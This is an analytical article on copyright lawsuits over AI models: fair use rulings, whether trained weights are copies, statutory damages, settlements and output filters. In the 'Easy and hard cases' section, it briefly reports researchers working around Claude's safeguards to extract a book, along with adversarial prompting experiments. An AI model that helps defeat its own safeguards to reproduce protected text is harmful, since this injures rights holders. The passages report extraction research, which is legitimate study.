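The largest pending dispute combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news organizations before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. They also argue that damages should be calculated per article, which at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work would come to about $8.1 billion if they won on everything.

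PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes the publishers' brief. The publishers say that OpenAI copied whole articles both to train its models and to feed ChatGPT's answers, and that both uses serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. They rely on *Warhol*, a 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, in which the Supreme Court examined the purpose of a specific use and the justification for the copying. The publishers say that OpenAI has no such justification, because its own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalize. They also accuse OpenAI of designing its text-extraction software to strip copyright notices.

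OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models learn from the articles and do not reproduce them. OpenAI supports this with its figure of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations. The figure is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces the articles, but less relevant to the publishers' argument about justification, which would stand even if the number were zero. Alsup's approach weakens the publishers' point about generalization. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained without the plaintiffs' books, but held that copying them was still reasonable because training needs so much text.

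Hendrix reports that on November 6 Stein allowed outsiders to the case to file 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from non-parties. News, publishing, music and writers' organizations support the plaintiffs, while technology companies, library associations and digital rights groups support OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI published excerpts from twenty filings that favor fair use, the last of them from the United States government. The government is not a party, and its opinion does not bind Stein. Ross had also tried to use a Justice Department statement in its appeal. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters denied that the statement helped Ross's fair use defense. The Third Circuit later ruled against Ross.

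OpenAI's selection does not include one of the more useful briefs, which came from the Wikimedia Foundation, the organization that runs Wikipedia. The foundation told Stein that training the models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. Stein could rule differently on the two questions in that way, but he had not ruled as of November 11.

### Concord v. Anthropic

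Concord Music Group and other music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California to find that Anthropic had directly infringed 499 works by copying them for training and by reproducing them in Claude's answers. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), Anthropic argues that training is transformative and that Lee must judge it separately from the outputs. Anthropic also says that the lyrics were a tiny fraction of the web text it collected and that the publishers have no evidence of market harm.

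Anthropic also argues that its users, not the company, make any copies that appear in Claude's answers. Under American law, a direct infringer must cause the copying, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. The owner of a copy shop does not directly infringe when a customer photocopies a book there. On this argument, a user who asks Claude for a song's lyrics is like that customer.

The photocopier comparison seems weak when the prompt is simple, because a photocopier's customer brings the book, while someone who types a song title supplies almost none of the lyrics. It is much stronger if the user pastes in most of a song or works hard to get around a refusal. The outcome may therefore depend mostly on the prompts in the record, as it did in the Munich lyrics case. If Lee agrees with Anthropic, the publishers could still try to hold the company responsible for its users' infringement,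 but they would have to prove more than the copying itself.

Anthropic has agreed to keep its guardrails against lyrics. It also sent Lee the *Doe v. GitHub* opinion the day after the Ninth Circuit issued it, because the publishers' case also includes a claim about missing copyright notices. The opinion binds Lee, unlike Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings. The parties scheduled the motions for a hearing on October 21, 2026, and Lee had not decided them as of mid-October.

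### Whether outputs decide if training was fair

Before ruling in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria asked the lawyers whether training should count as transformative "without regard to what the language model ultimately enables people to produce" (Chhabria, 2025, *Judge Chhabria's 12 Questions re Fair Use and "Pirated" Books*). The briefs before Judge Stein take opposing positions on the same question.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who supports neither side, answers that outputs do matter. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that "transformativeness is measured by outputs under realistic conditions". He draws on two decades of cases about technologies, such as search engines and plagiarism checkers, that copy works to analyze them. He considers such copying fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and causes no significant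 market harm.

The Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, argues that training does not have a transformative purpose, and that even if it did, that would not settle the case. It points to a growing market for AI training licenses, including the *New York Times*'s deal with Amazon, and says that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against a developer. If the wrong is copying without a license, the company commits it by training, and later controls on the chatbot cannot undo it.

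Suppose two companies train identical models on the same unlicensed books, and both models memorize several chapters. The first company installs a filter that catches long copied passages, while the second lets its chatbot print them on request. Under Sag's test, the filter gives the first company a far better claim that its training was fair, even though both companies made the same copies and have the same text in their models' weights. Under the Copyright Alliance's reasoning, the two companies are in much the same position because neither paid for a license.

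Courts have accepted before that software added later can affect whether an earlier copy was lawful. In 2015, the Second Circuit held that Google's scanning of entire books was fair use, partly because Google limited the snippets it displayed. The Second Circuit's precedents bind Stein, so this decision favors Sag's approach in New York, although the Copyright Alliance argues that *Warhol* has since undermined the decisions on which AI companies rely.

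The license argument has done poorly so far. Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors are not entitled to a market for licensing their books as training data, even if one exists. Sag adds that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that a deal made to gain access or avoid a lawsuit does not prove a broader market exists. Alsup's and Chhabria's rulings fit Sag's position better than the Copyright Alliance's, but *Ross* does not, because the company lost for building a competing product even though its outputs did not copy the source. Outputs seem to be one important consideration among several, and a developer that competes directly with its source may benefit little from filtering its outputs.

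Sag's phrase "realistic conditions" is also open to dispute. A judge could look at a sample of all conversations or only at requests for protected text, and copying would look far rarer in the first. Extraction that depends on defeating safeguards probably falls outside any sensible definition, but the *Times*'s prompts are harder to classify. The definition affects what a filter needs to do, because one that prevents copying in typical conversations may still fail when someone asks for a protected text by name.

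Anthropic's argument in *Concord* goes further than Sag's. If Lee judges training entirely apart from outputs, the company could win on training even if Claude had printed lyrics, and a filter would matter only to the separate claim over those outputs. In *Bartz*, Anthropic benefited because Alsup considered training and outputs together, but he left the authors free to sue again if infringing outputs ever reached users. A developer relying on his reasoning would have to keep its filters working for as long as it offers the model.

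## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

An output filter protects a developer only against claims about outputs. If a model's weights are themselves a copy of a song or a novel, the infringement takes place during training, whether or not a user ever sees the text. Lemley and Cooper explain that creating such a model would be direct infringement, and so would copying it, for example by downloading one of Meta's Llama 3 models to a company server. A business that had never trained a model could therefore be liable for a model file it hosts.

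The theory that a trained model is itself a copy would also help rights holders whose works a company copied abroad. Copyright is territorial, so a British court can't normally apply British law to training on American servers. But if the finished model is a copy, bringing it into Britain may be a separate act that British law covers. In the United States, section 503 of the Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, which could in principle include a model.

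A copy in the weights could still be legal. American developers could argue fair use, as Anthropic did successfully in *Bartz*. EU law has no general defense like fair use, so whether a model is a copy matters more there.

Early American lawsuits made the broader claim that a model is an adaptation of everything in its training data. Courts generally rejected it, including in *Kadrey*. The newer theory applies only to works that the weights encode, so it requires evidence that they encode a given work. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal scholarship site, raised the issue for EU law in July, noting that models can reproduce exact training content even though they don't store it as a hard drive would. That November, a London court and a Munich court ruled a week apart and reached opposite results.

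### GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on November 11, 2025. OpenAI had argued that its models do not store particular texts and that their parameters, or weights, only reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs, and that the text and data mining exception covered any copying.

The judges first compared the lyrics in the training data with what ChatGPT had produced using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They concluded that the songs were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence.

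The judges held that lyrics encoded in this way are a reproduction in law, which requires something physical to embody the work, because the model's parameters embody them. According to a translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), they considered it irrelevant whether the process was described as storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, as reflecting relationships between words. The decisive fact was that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model".

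The court also considered it irrelevant that the weights represent the lyrics only as probabilities. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a reproduction exists if people can perceive the work with technical aids. An MP3 file, for example, can be a copy of a song even though no one can hear the song without a player. The comparison is imperfect, since an MP3 player produces the same song every time and a chatbot may not produce the same lyrics.

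The court accepted that developers engaged in text and data mining may analyze grammar, common terms and the relationships between meanings, as well as an author's word choice and range of expression, and turn the results into parameters. In the court's view, OpenAI went beyond analysis because its models had memorized the lyrics in full, which interfered with the songwriters' ability to exploit their work. This distinction will be harder to apply to a novel of which a model has memorized scattered passages than to a song, although the EU reproduction right also covers copies of part of a work.

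The court also refused to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and operated them, and the prompts were too simple to account for the content. Anthropic is similarly arguing in *Concord* that its users are responsible, but under an American rule on who causes a copy.

GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages against two OpenAI companies. The court dismissed only a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Taylor Wessing explains that GEMA's successful claims covered both the copies in the models and the outputs. Filtering the outputs would therefore not be enough, and OpenAI would need to license the songs, train a new model or find a reliable way to make the existing one unlearn them. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

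The same court has since extended its reasoning to music, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court replied that suggestive prompts can steer a model but repeating an identical prompt does not, because the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same. The court accepted a single matching output per work as sufficient proof because it had ruled out both steering and chance. It also declined to appoint an expert, because Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation for the matches.

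### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model whose weights anyone can download. The training had taken place outside the United Kingdom, so Getty relied on British rules against importing or distributing an "infringing copy". It therefore had to show that the model itself was an infringing copy.

The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled against Getty on this point on November 4, 2025. She agreed that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, because British law defines copying to include electronic storage in any medium, which covers the cloud. But she held that something can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point. She drew on *Sony v Ball*, a case about games consoles, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held the game's data. She found that Stable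 Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

That finding rested on expert evidence that the model learns the statistics of patterns in its training images. The experts pointed out that the dataset took up about 220 terabytes and the weights only 3.44 gigabytes, so the weights could not store all the images. Smith accepted that a model can memorize some things, such as watermarks that appear very often in the training data, but Getty had neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any of the works in the case.

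The dataset was about 64,000 times the size of the weights, so the model could not have stored every image, but it could have stored a few of them well. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's former chief executive, used a similar comparison in 2022 to make the opposite point, saying the company had "squished" a hundred terabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes. The writer Ted Chiang has described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, referring to an image format that saves space by discarding detail. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a model discards most of the detail in most of its training data but preserves some of the data exactly. Researchers have extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, but Getty did not show that any of its own images were among them.

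The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026 and has yet to give judgment.

### How far the two rulings conflict

Taylor Wessing considers the two approaches comparable and attributes the different results to the evidence. GEMA had outputs that closely matched its songs, while Getty had nothing similar for its photographs. Part of the reason may be that most agency photographs probably appear online far less often than a famous lyric.

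On this view, both judgments could be right. Smith's reasoning about the memory chip suggests that weights could be an infringing copy if a claimant proved that they contained a particular photograph. But she also accepted that, in general, learning patterns differs from storing works, a distinction the Munich judges considered irrelevant once a lyric could be reproduced. It is unclear how a British court would rule if a claimant proved memorization but an expert still insisted that the weights held only statistics.

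The statutes differ as well. The Munich court applied the EU's very broad reproduction right, while Smith had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" under a British statute. A Court of Justice ruling could settle the issue across the EU, but since Brexit it would not bind British courts.

### Like Company v. Google

A case before the Court of Justice raises this issue, but the court may not decide it. The Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google, alleging that Google used its articles to train Gemini's models and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. A court near Budapest sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

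In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges to reject both training questions as inadmissible. One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained on the articles. The other was that Like Company relies on a special right of press publishers that covers only the "online use" of their publications, and he does not consider training to be such a use.

Szpunar discusses training anyway, for completeness, but warns in his introduction that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German news report on the opinion, describes a limit to his view that the text and data mining exception normally permits training. Because the exception requires lawful access, developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow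 libraries. If the court adopted that limit, training a model on a collection like Books3 would be a problem under EU law even if the model had memorized nothing.

Szpunar's opinion also has a passage headed "The trained model in itself", but it is in the hypothetical part of his analysis. The press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union does not mention the status of the finished model. Szpunar's general view of training doesn't contradict the Munich ruling, which denied the exception to copies that remain in the weights but not to copies made to build a dataset. The two would conflict only if he also applied the exception to copies in the weights.

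Szpunar thinks the dispute is really about retrieval. In his view, whether retrieval infringes the reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and on how recognizably its answer reuses the wording. A provider would generally infringe the separate right of making the article available to the public if its answers systematically reused the wording. Either right could be infringed even if the model's weights did not contain the article.

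The Court of Justice often follows its advocates general. The judges are still deliberating, but if they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will leave open whether weights can be a copy. The appeal in *GEMA v. OpenAI* might then be a better opportunity to settle that question, since a German court could refer it to the Court of Justice on facts that include memorized text.

### When does memorized text become a legal copy?

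American courts have not ruled on the question either. The Copyright Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", directly or with the aid of a machine. That could describe a model that reproduces a song, but Congress did not have in mind a machine that might reproduce the song on one attempt and fail on the next.

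Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that if a model can generate long verbatim passages of *Harry Potter*, at least those passages must be encoded in its weights. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly reasons that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case in support.

In *WIPO Conversations on AI*, a statement to the World Intellectual Property Organization, Google's copyright counsel, Ana Ramalho, argues that memorization is not reproduction. She says that researchers use "memorization" in testing to express how likely a model's outputs are to resemble parts of its training data, and that this differs from the everyday meaning. Nobody can point to the part of a model that holds a given song. Lemley and Cooper explain that even the people who build models typically don't know where a model stores particular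 information.

But the likelihood that Ramalho describes comes from the model's weights. When researchers generated *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B with random sampling switched off, the same prompt produced the same text every time.

A related objection is that memorization is incidental, because developers want their models to learn general patterns and gain little when a model recites a chorus. This might help a fair use defense, but it is a weak argument that no reproduction took place, because the EU definition of reproduction does not depend on what the copier intended. EU law does exempt some incidental copies, but only temporary ones, and text in a model's weights lasts as long as the model does.

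Lemley and Cooper expect courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. If the model merely holds information from which someone could assemble the text with the right prompts, the output might infringe but the model probably would not. They are predicting how courts will apply current American law, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these lawsuits, including Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper also helped write the earlier essay on when text is in the weights, which complements this article's account of when the law would call that text a copy.

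### Easy and hard cases

If a chatbot prints a song's lyrics when a user asks for them by title, the lyrics easily pass the functional test, because the user supplies almost nothing, needs no special skill and gets most of the song. The test would give the same result as the Munich judgment on the facts of that case.

Suppose a model produces a 50-token passage from a novel once in 5,000 attempts on average when prompted with the text just before it. The model has almost certainly memorized the passage, because that rate means it gives each correct token a probability of about 84%. But a user would need the preceding text to write the prompt, and the passage itself to recognize the one correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. That isn't straightforward, so under this test the model probably doesn't contain a copy of the passage in the legal sense.

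The Munich court might disagree. In the Suno case, it accepted repeated attempts with the same prompt as evidence because they do not change the model, and one match per work was enough. A rights holder with a large computing budget could use that reasoning to argue that a match on even the 5,000th attempt shows the model already contained a copy. OpenAI could answer that a work is not "reproducibly" contained in a model that almost never reproduces it. The simple chats about song lyrics did not require the judges to decide how often a model must reproduce a work to meet that standard.

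Many real cases fall between these two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book, but only after researchers worked around its safeguards and spent about $120. Llama 3.1 70B needed just the first few characters of the book as a prompt, but it also needed a search method that most users would not know how to run. Whether getting the text this way counts as straightforward may depend on whether a judge has in mind an ordinary customer or a competent programmer.

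Whether a trained model counts as a copy may also depend on whether the judge tests the model or the product. A filter can make a lyric very hard to get from a chatbot even though the underlying model would produce it immediately. Lemley and Cooper distinguish between the two. A test of what the model contains seems to require running it without the filter, which an open-weight model doesn't have.

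Under a functional test, the same file could be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. This is odd, but it fits the rule that infringement is judged work by work. A stranger consequence is that a model could become a copy after its release, without any change to its weights, because someone found a better prompt. Even a developer that tested its model carefully could not be sure that its legal position would stay the same.

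## How legal risk turns into engineering decisions

Developers have to decide which controls are worth their cost before the courts settle what counts as a copy. Much of that decision depends on how much they would have to pay if they lost a case. In the United States, that amount depends mainly on how many works a company copied, and much less on how often its chatbot prints them.

### Damages per work

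In the United States, the owner of a copyright registered in time can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of lost sales. A court normally sets them between $750 and $30,000 per work. It can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know the copying was illegal. The owner gets one award per work, however many copies the infringer made.

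A filter can reduce a company's damages only so far. If it blocks 99 of every 100 copies of an article, the one that gets through can still support a full award. If the training itself was infringing, the company owes the award even if the filter is perfect. Leaving the article out of the dataset avoids both problems. Filters can still help a company win on fair use, as Anthropic's did in *Bartz*, but leaving works out of the dataset does more to limit damages if the company loses.

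Statutory damages for the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft would total $8.1 billion at the usual minimum of $750 per work. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, they would total $1.62 trillion, which no court is likely to award. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) seeks "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages".

OpenAI disputes most of the count. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, it says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the works in its training data. That would lower the minimum damages to about $4.7 billion. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI also disputes the ownership and registration of millions of articles.

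The largest reduction in statutory damages would come from counting each newspaper issue, rather than each article, as one work. The parties dispute which to count because the Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. The *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, for a minimum of about $4.5 billion. A daily newspaper would have published roughly 35,000 issues in that period, so counting issues would cut the minimum to about $26 million. A finding of willful infringement could still raise the total to more than $5 billion.

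So the minimum changes by a factor of about 170 depending on the answer to a question unrelated to how a language model works. A developer could assess the engineering correctly and still misjudge its exposure by billions of dollars.

The legal pressure also depends on whether a work is registered. Publishers routinely register books and newspapers, but few people register blog posts or forum comments. A company that wanted to reduce its exposure to statutory damages would start by screening out or licensing registered works, even if its models had memorized more unregistered text.

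### The *Bartz* settlement

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* put a price on this risk. Judge Alsup had ruled that the training was fair use but the pirated library was not, and Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial over the piracy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works and a payment of about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, four times the usual minimum of $750. If Anthropic had lost at trial, the total could have ranged from about $362 million at that minimum to about $72 billion at $150,000 per work.

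The settlement covers only a fraction of the more than seven million files Anthropic had downloaded, partly because each book needed a timely copyright registration and either an ISBN or an Amazon identification number.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. By then rights holders had claimed 91% of the works. Two law firms then appealed their exclusion from the attorneys' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that a class member also appealed, partly over the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

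Despite the appeals, the settlement administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. These cover about 70% of each award, or roughly $2,200 per work, according to an estimate in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). The rest will follow Anthropic's last installment of $450 million.

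The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) imposes one technical duty. Within 30 days of final judgment, Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. It may keep its scans of printed books and any files that the law requires it to preserve. About a hundred authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, so Anthropic might have to keep some of the pirated files as evidence.

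The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to change any model. Some class members asked the court to order Anthropic to delete models or have Claude cite its sources, but Judge Martínez-Olguín ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic also stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of the two pirate collections. If that is correct, deleting those models would not have removed these copies.

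The agreement releases Anthropic only from claims over past downloading, scanning, storage and training involving the listed works. The release doesn't cover Claude's outputs or anything that happened after August 25, 2025, and the agreement gives Anthropic no license for future training. An author who accepted the $3,000 could still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of the book.

The settlement therefore gives developers a strong financial reason to record where their books came from, but much less reason to prevent memorization, because Anthropic would have owed the same amount even if its models had memorized nothing.

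### A promise to keep lyrics blocked

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a court order applies directly to the safeguards Anthropic uses against printing lyrics. The music publishers sued in October 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. They wanted Anthropic to keep those safeguards and to stop using unlicensed copies of their lyrics to train future models.

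The two sides settled the first request with a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Lee approved on January 2, 2025. Anthropic must maintain the safeguards, called "guardrails" in the agreement, and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may redesign them as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness.

During the lawsuit, the publishers can report guardrail failures to Anthropic, which must investigate and either explain in writing how and when it will fix the problem or say that it won't. If the answer doesn't satisfy the publishers, they can ask Lee to step in quickly. The agreement sets no test for the guardrails and no maximum failure rate, so the parties haven't specified what evidence would settle a dispute over whether a redesign had weakened them.

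The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers expressly states that it is not an admission of liability, so Universal Music Group went too far when it described the deal as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims over outputs (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*). Anthropic said that it already had processes to prevent infringement and that the deal was consistent with its priorities (PYMNTS, *Anthropic reaches agreement with music publishers over AI copyright dispute*).

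The agreement did not resolve the publishers' request for an injunction on training, which Lee denied in March 2025. She found that the publishers had not clearly defined which works the injunction would cover, and had not shown harm that money could not repair later. Anthropic is therefore legally bound to keep lyrics out of Claude's answers, but no order requires it to keep them out of its training data while the case continues.

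Lee also dismissed the publishers' original claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, but she allowed the publishers to try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the publishers had not shown that users' prompts had generated copies of the lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its own motion.

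### Chat logs as evidence

Litigation can also make a company reveal how well its controls work, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. The duty to save new logs ended that September.

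Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) to handing over "20 million private ChatGPT user conversations", but a federal judge in New York ruled against the company on January 5, 2026 (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026).

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation of protected books and news articles. They could therefore show how often ChatGPT reproduced such text without the filter.

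OpenAI now uses the logs in its defense. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites its expert's figure of 24 verbatim copies in 20 million conversations alongside the publishers' own estimates, which range from about one copy per 900,000 conversations for the *Times* and a group of regional newspapers to one per 50 million for *The Intercept*, a much smaller publication. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI cites from the logs were 29 and 43 words long. In a separate motion against book authors with the same title (2026), OpenAI says at most 0.00007% of conversation logs, or about one in 1.4 million, contained text from their books.

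PPC Land reports that the parties' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations, which matches the 20 million and 88 million logs combined. That is one alleged regurgitation per 1.6 million conversations. If copying had been far more common before the filter, the combined rate should have been higher than the rate in the smaller sample, but it was lower. This is only weak evidence that the filter made little difference in ordinary use, because the experts may have searched the two sets differently.

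The experts also tried to make the models reproduce text. OpenAI's expert sent more than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including some to versions of GPT that were never public. OpenAI says those prompts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works and, on average, recovered less than 4.4% of each copied work. Since the *Times* alone asserts claims over six million articles, 2.6% could mean more than 100,000 works with some copied text, and statutory damages depend on the number of works.

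A company that expects a court to inspect its logs has good reason to keep copied text out of them. It also has a reason to keep fewer logs, but deleting them can create legal risk too. The publishers have asked for sanctions over deleted logs, and PPC Land reports that they are holding back the part of their motion about ChatGPT's outputs until the court decides that request.

### Customers who have to keep the filter on

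Many companies that use a chatbot worry about copyright claims over what it writes for them. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend its commercial customers against copyright suits over the output of its Copilot products and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement, a promise known as an indemnity. It covers only customers who use the filters and other safeguards built into the product and do not deliberately try to generate infringing material.

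Microsoft later extended the promise to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Those customers must use a list of safeguards, including a filter for protected text. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, similarly requires business customers to block Copilot suggestions that match public code. OpenAI introduced its own indemnity in November 2023, but it doesn't cover customers who disable or ignore its safety features.

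The condition makes commercial sense because Microsoft takes on its customers' legal risk and wants to control how large that risk is. Customers who turn off the filter lose this protection, even if nobody ever sues them. This can lead thousands of businesses to use the filter even if they have never read a fair use ruling.

An indemnity is weak evidence that a filter works. A company may offer one because the filter is very effective, or because copied output is so rare that paying for a few lawsuits costs less than losing corporate customers.

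### The European code of practice

European regulators can require controls without waiting for an author to sue. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet that duty. Its copyright chapter has five measures:

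1. adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put it into practice;
2. collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, without getting around paywalls, and exclude sites that EU courts or authorities recognize as persistent infringers;
3. follow robots.txt and other recognized machine-readable opt-outs;
4. use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing outputs, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of service;
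5. name a contact person and accept complaints from rights holders.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing the copyright chapter gives a company a recognized way to demonstrate that it meets its legal duty on copyright. xAI and Meta have the same duty but must demonstrate compliance by other means.

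The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require changes. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

This pressure differs from that of a claim for $750 per work. The Act does not require the AI Office to check training data work by work, so an inspection is more likely to concern whether a company has a working copyright policy than whether its model has memorized a particular novel. The measure on outputs names a technical control, but "appropriate and proportionate" is loose enough to cover filters of very different quality. Following every measure in the Code also gives a company no legal protection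 against a lawsuit from a songwriter or publisher.

### Which controls did lawsuits cause?

Whether a company adopted a control before or after a lawsuit doesn't establish whether copyright was the reason. Company lawyers anticipate claims before anyone sues, and engineers often want the same control for other reasons.

OpenAI gave several reasons in June 2022 for removing duplicate images from the training data of DALL-E 2, its image generator. It wanted the model to create original pictures, and it noted that exact copies could raise questions of copyright, ownership and privacy. Copyright was therefore one of its stated reasons before the first major suits against image generators, which came in January 2023.

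In the table, "documented" means that a court record or the company's own statement connects the control to legal risk. "Plausible" means that the timing or circumstances are consistent with a connection, but there is no such record or statement.

| Control | Date adopted | Related lawsuit | Other motives | Role of legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes duplicate text from training data | By 2020, for GPT-3 | None yet | Less redundant data, reliable testing | No documented role |
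| GitHub offers a filter for code that matches public code | Mid-2022 | *Doe v. GitHub*, November 2022 | Complaints from programmers, sales to businesses | Plausible; the suit came later |
| OpenAI lets websites block ChatGPT's browsing through robots.txt | March 2023 | Authors' suits from June 2023; the *Times*'s suit in December | Established web practice, relations with publishers that sell licenses | Plausible |
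| Microsoft requires filters for its indemnity | September 2023 | Suits against several AI companies | Sales to businesses | Documented |
| Anthropic buys and scans printed books | From 2024 | *Bartz*, August 2024 | More books without license fees | Documented, before the suit |
| Anthropic blocks song lyrics | By August 2024 | *Concord*, October 2023 | Company policy on infringement | Unclear for adoption; documented for the duty to keep it |
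| OpenAI filters protected books and articles | By March 2026 | Authors' and publishers' suits | Privacy, original answers | Plausible |
| Anthropic destroys pirated files | Due August 2026 | *Bartz* | None apparent | Documented |

Deduplication is the clearest case of a control adopted for reasons other than legal risk. OpenAI's researchers said in their 2020 paper on GPT-3 that they removed near-duplicate documents to avoid redundancy and to keep test material out of the training data. In its recent motion against the book authors, the company still lists deduplication as a normal step in preparing data. Deduplication may well reduce memorization too.

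It is less clear whether legal risk led GitHub to build its Copilot filter. In 2021, before anyone had sued over Copilot, GitHub published a study of how often the tool recited code from its training data, and said it planned to help users detect such copies. The filter followed in 2022. Programmers were already complaining about copied code and missing licenses, so GitHub was probably thinking about a possible lawsuit. But a company selling a coding assistant to businesses would also want to spare them from checking every suggestion for someone else's license.

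The best evidence of legal risk changing a data decision comes from *Bartz*. According to internal records quoted in Alsup's fair use order, Anthropic had become less enthusiastic about training on pirated books "for legal reasons". It began buying printed books in bulk months before the authors sued. The prospect of liability, not the lawsuit itself, therefore caused the change. Anthropic still kept the pirated files until the settlement required it to destroy them.

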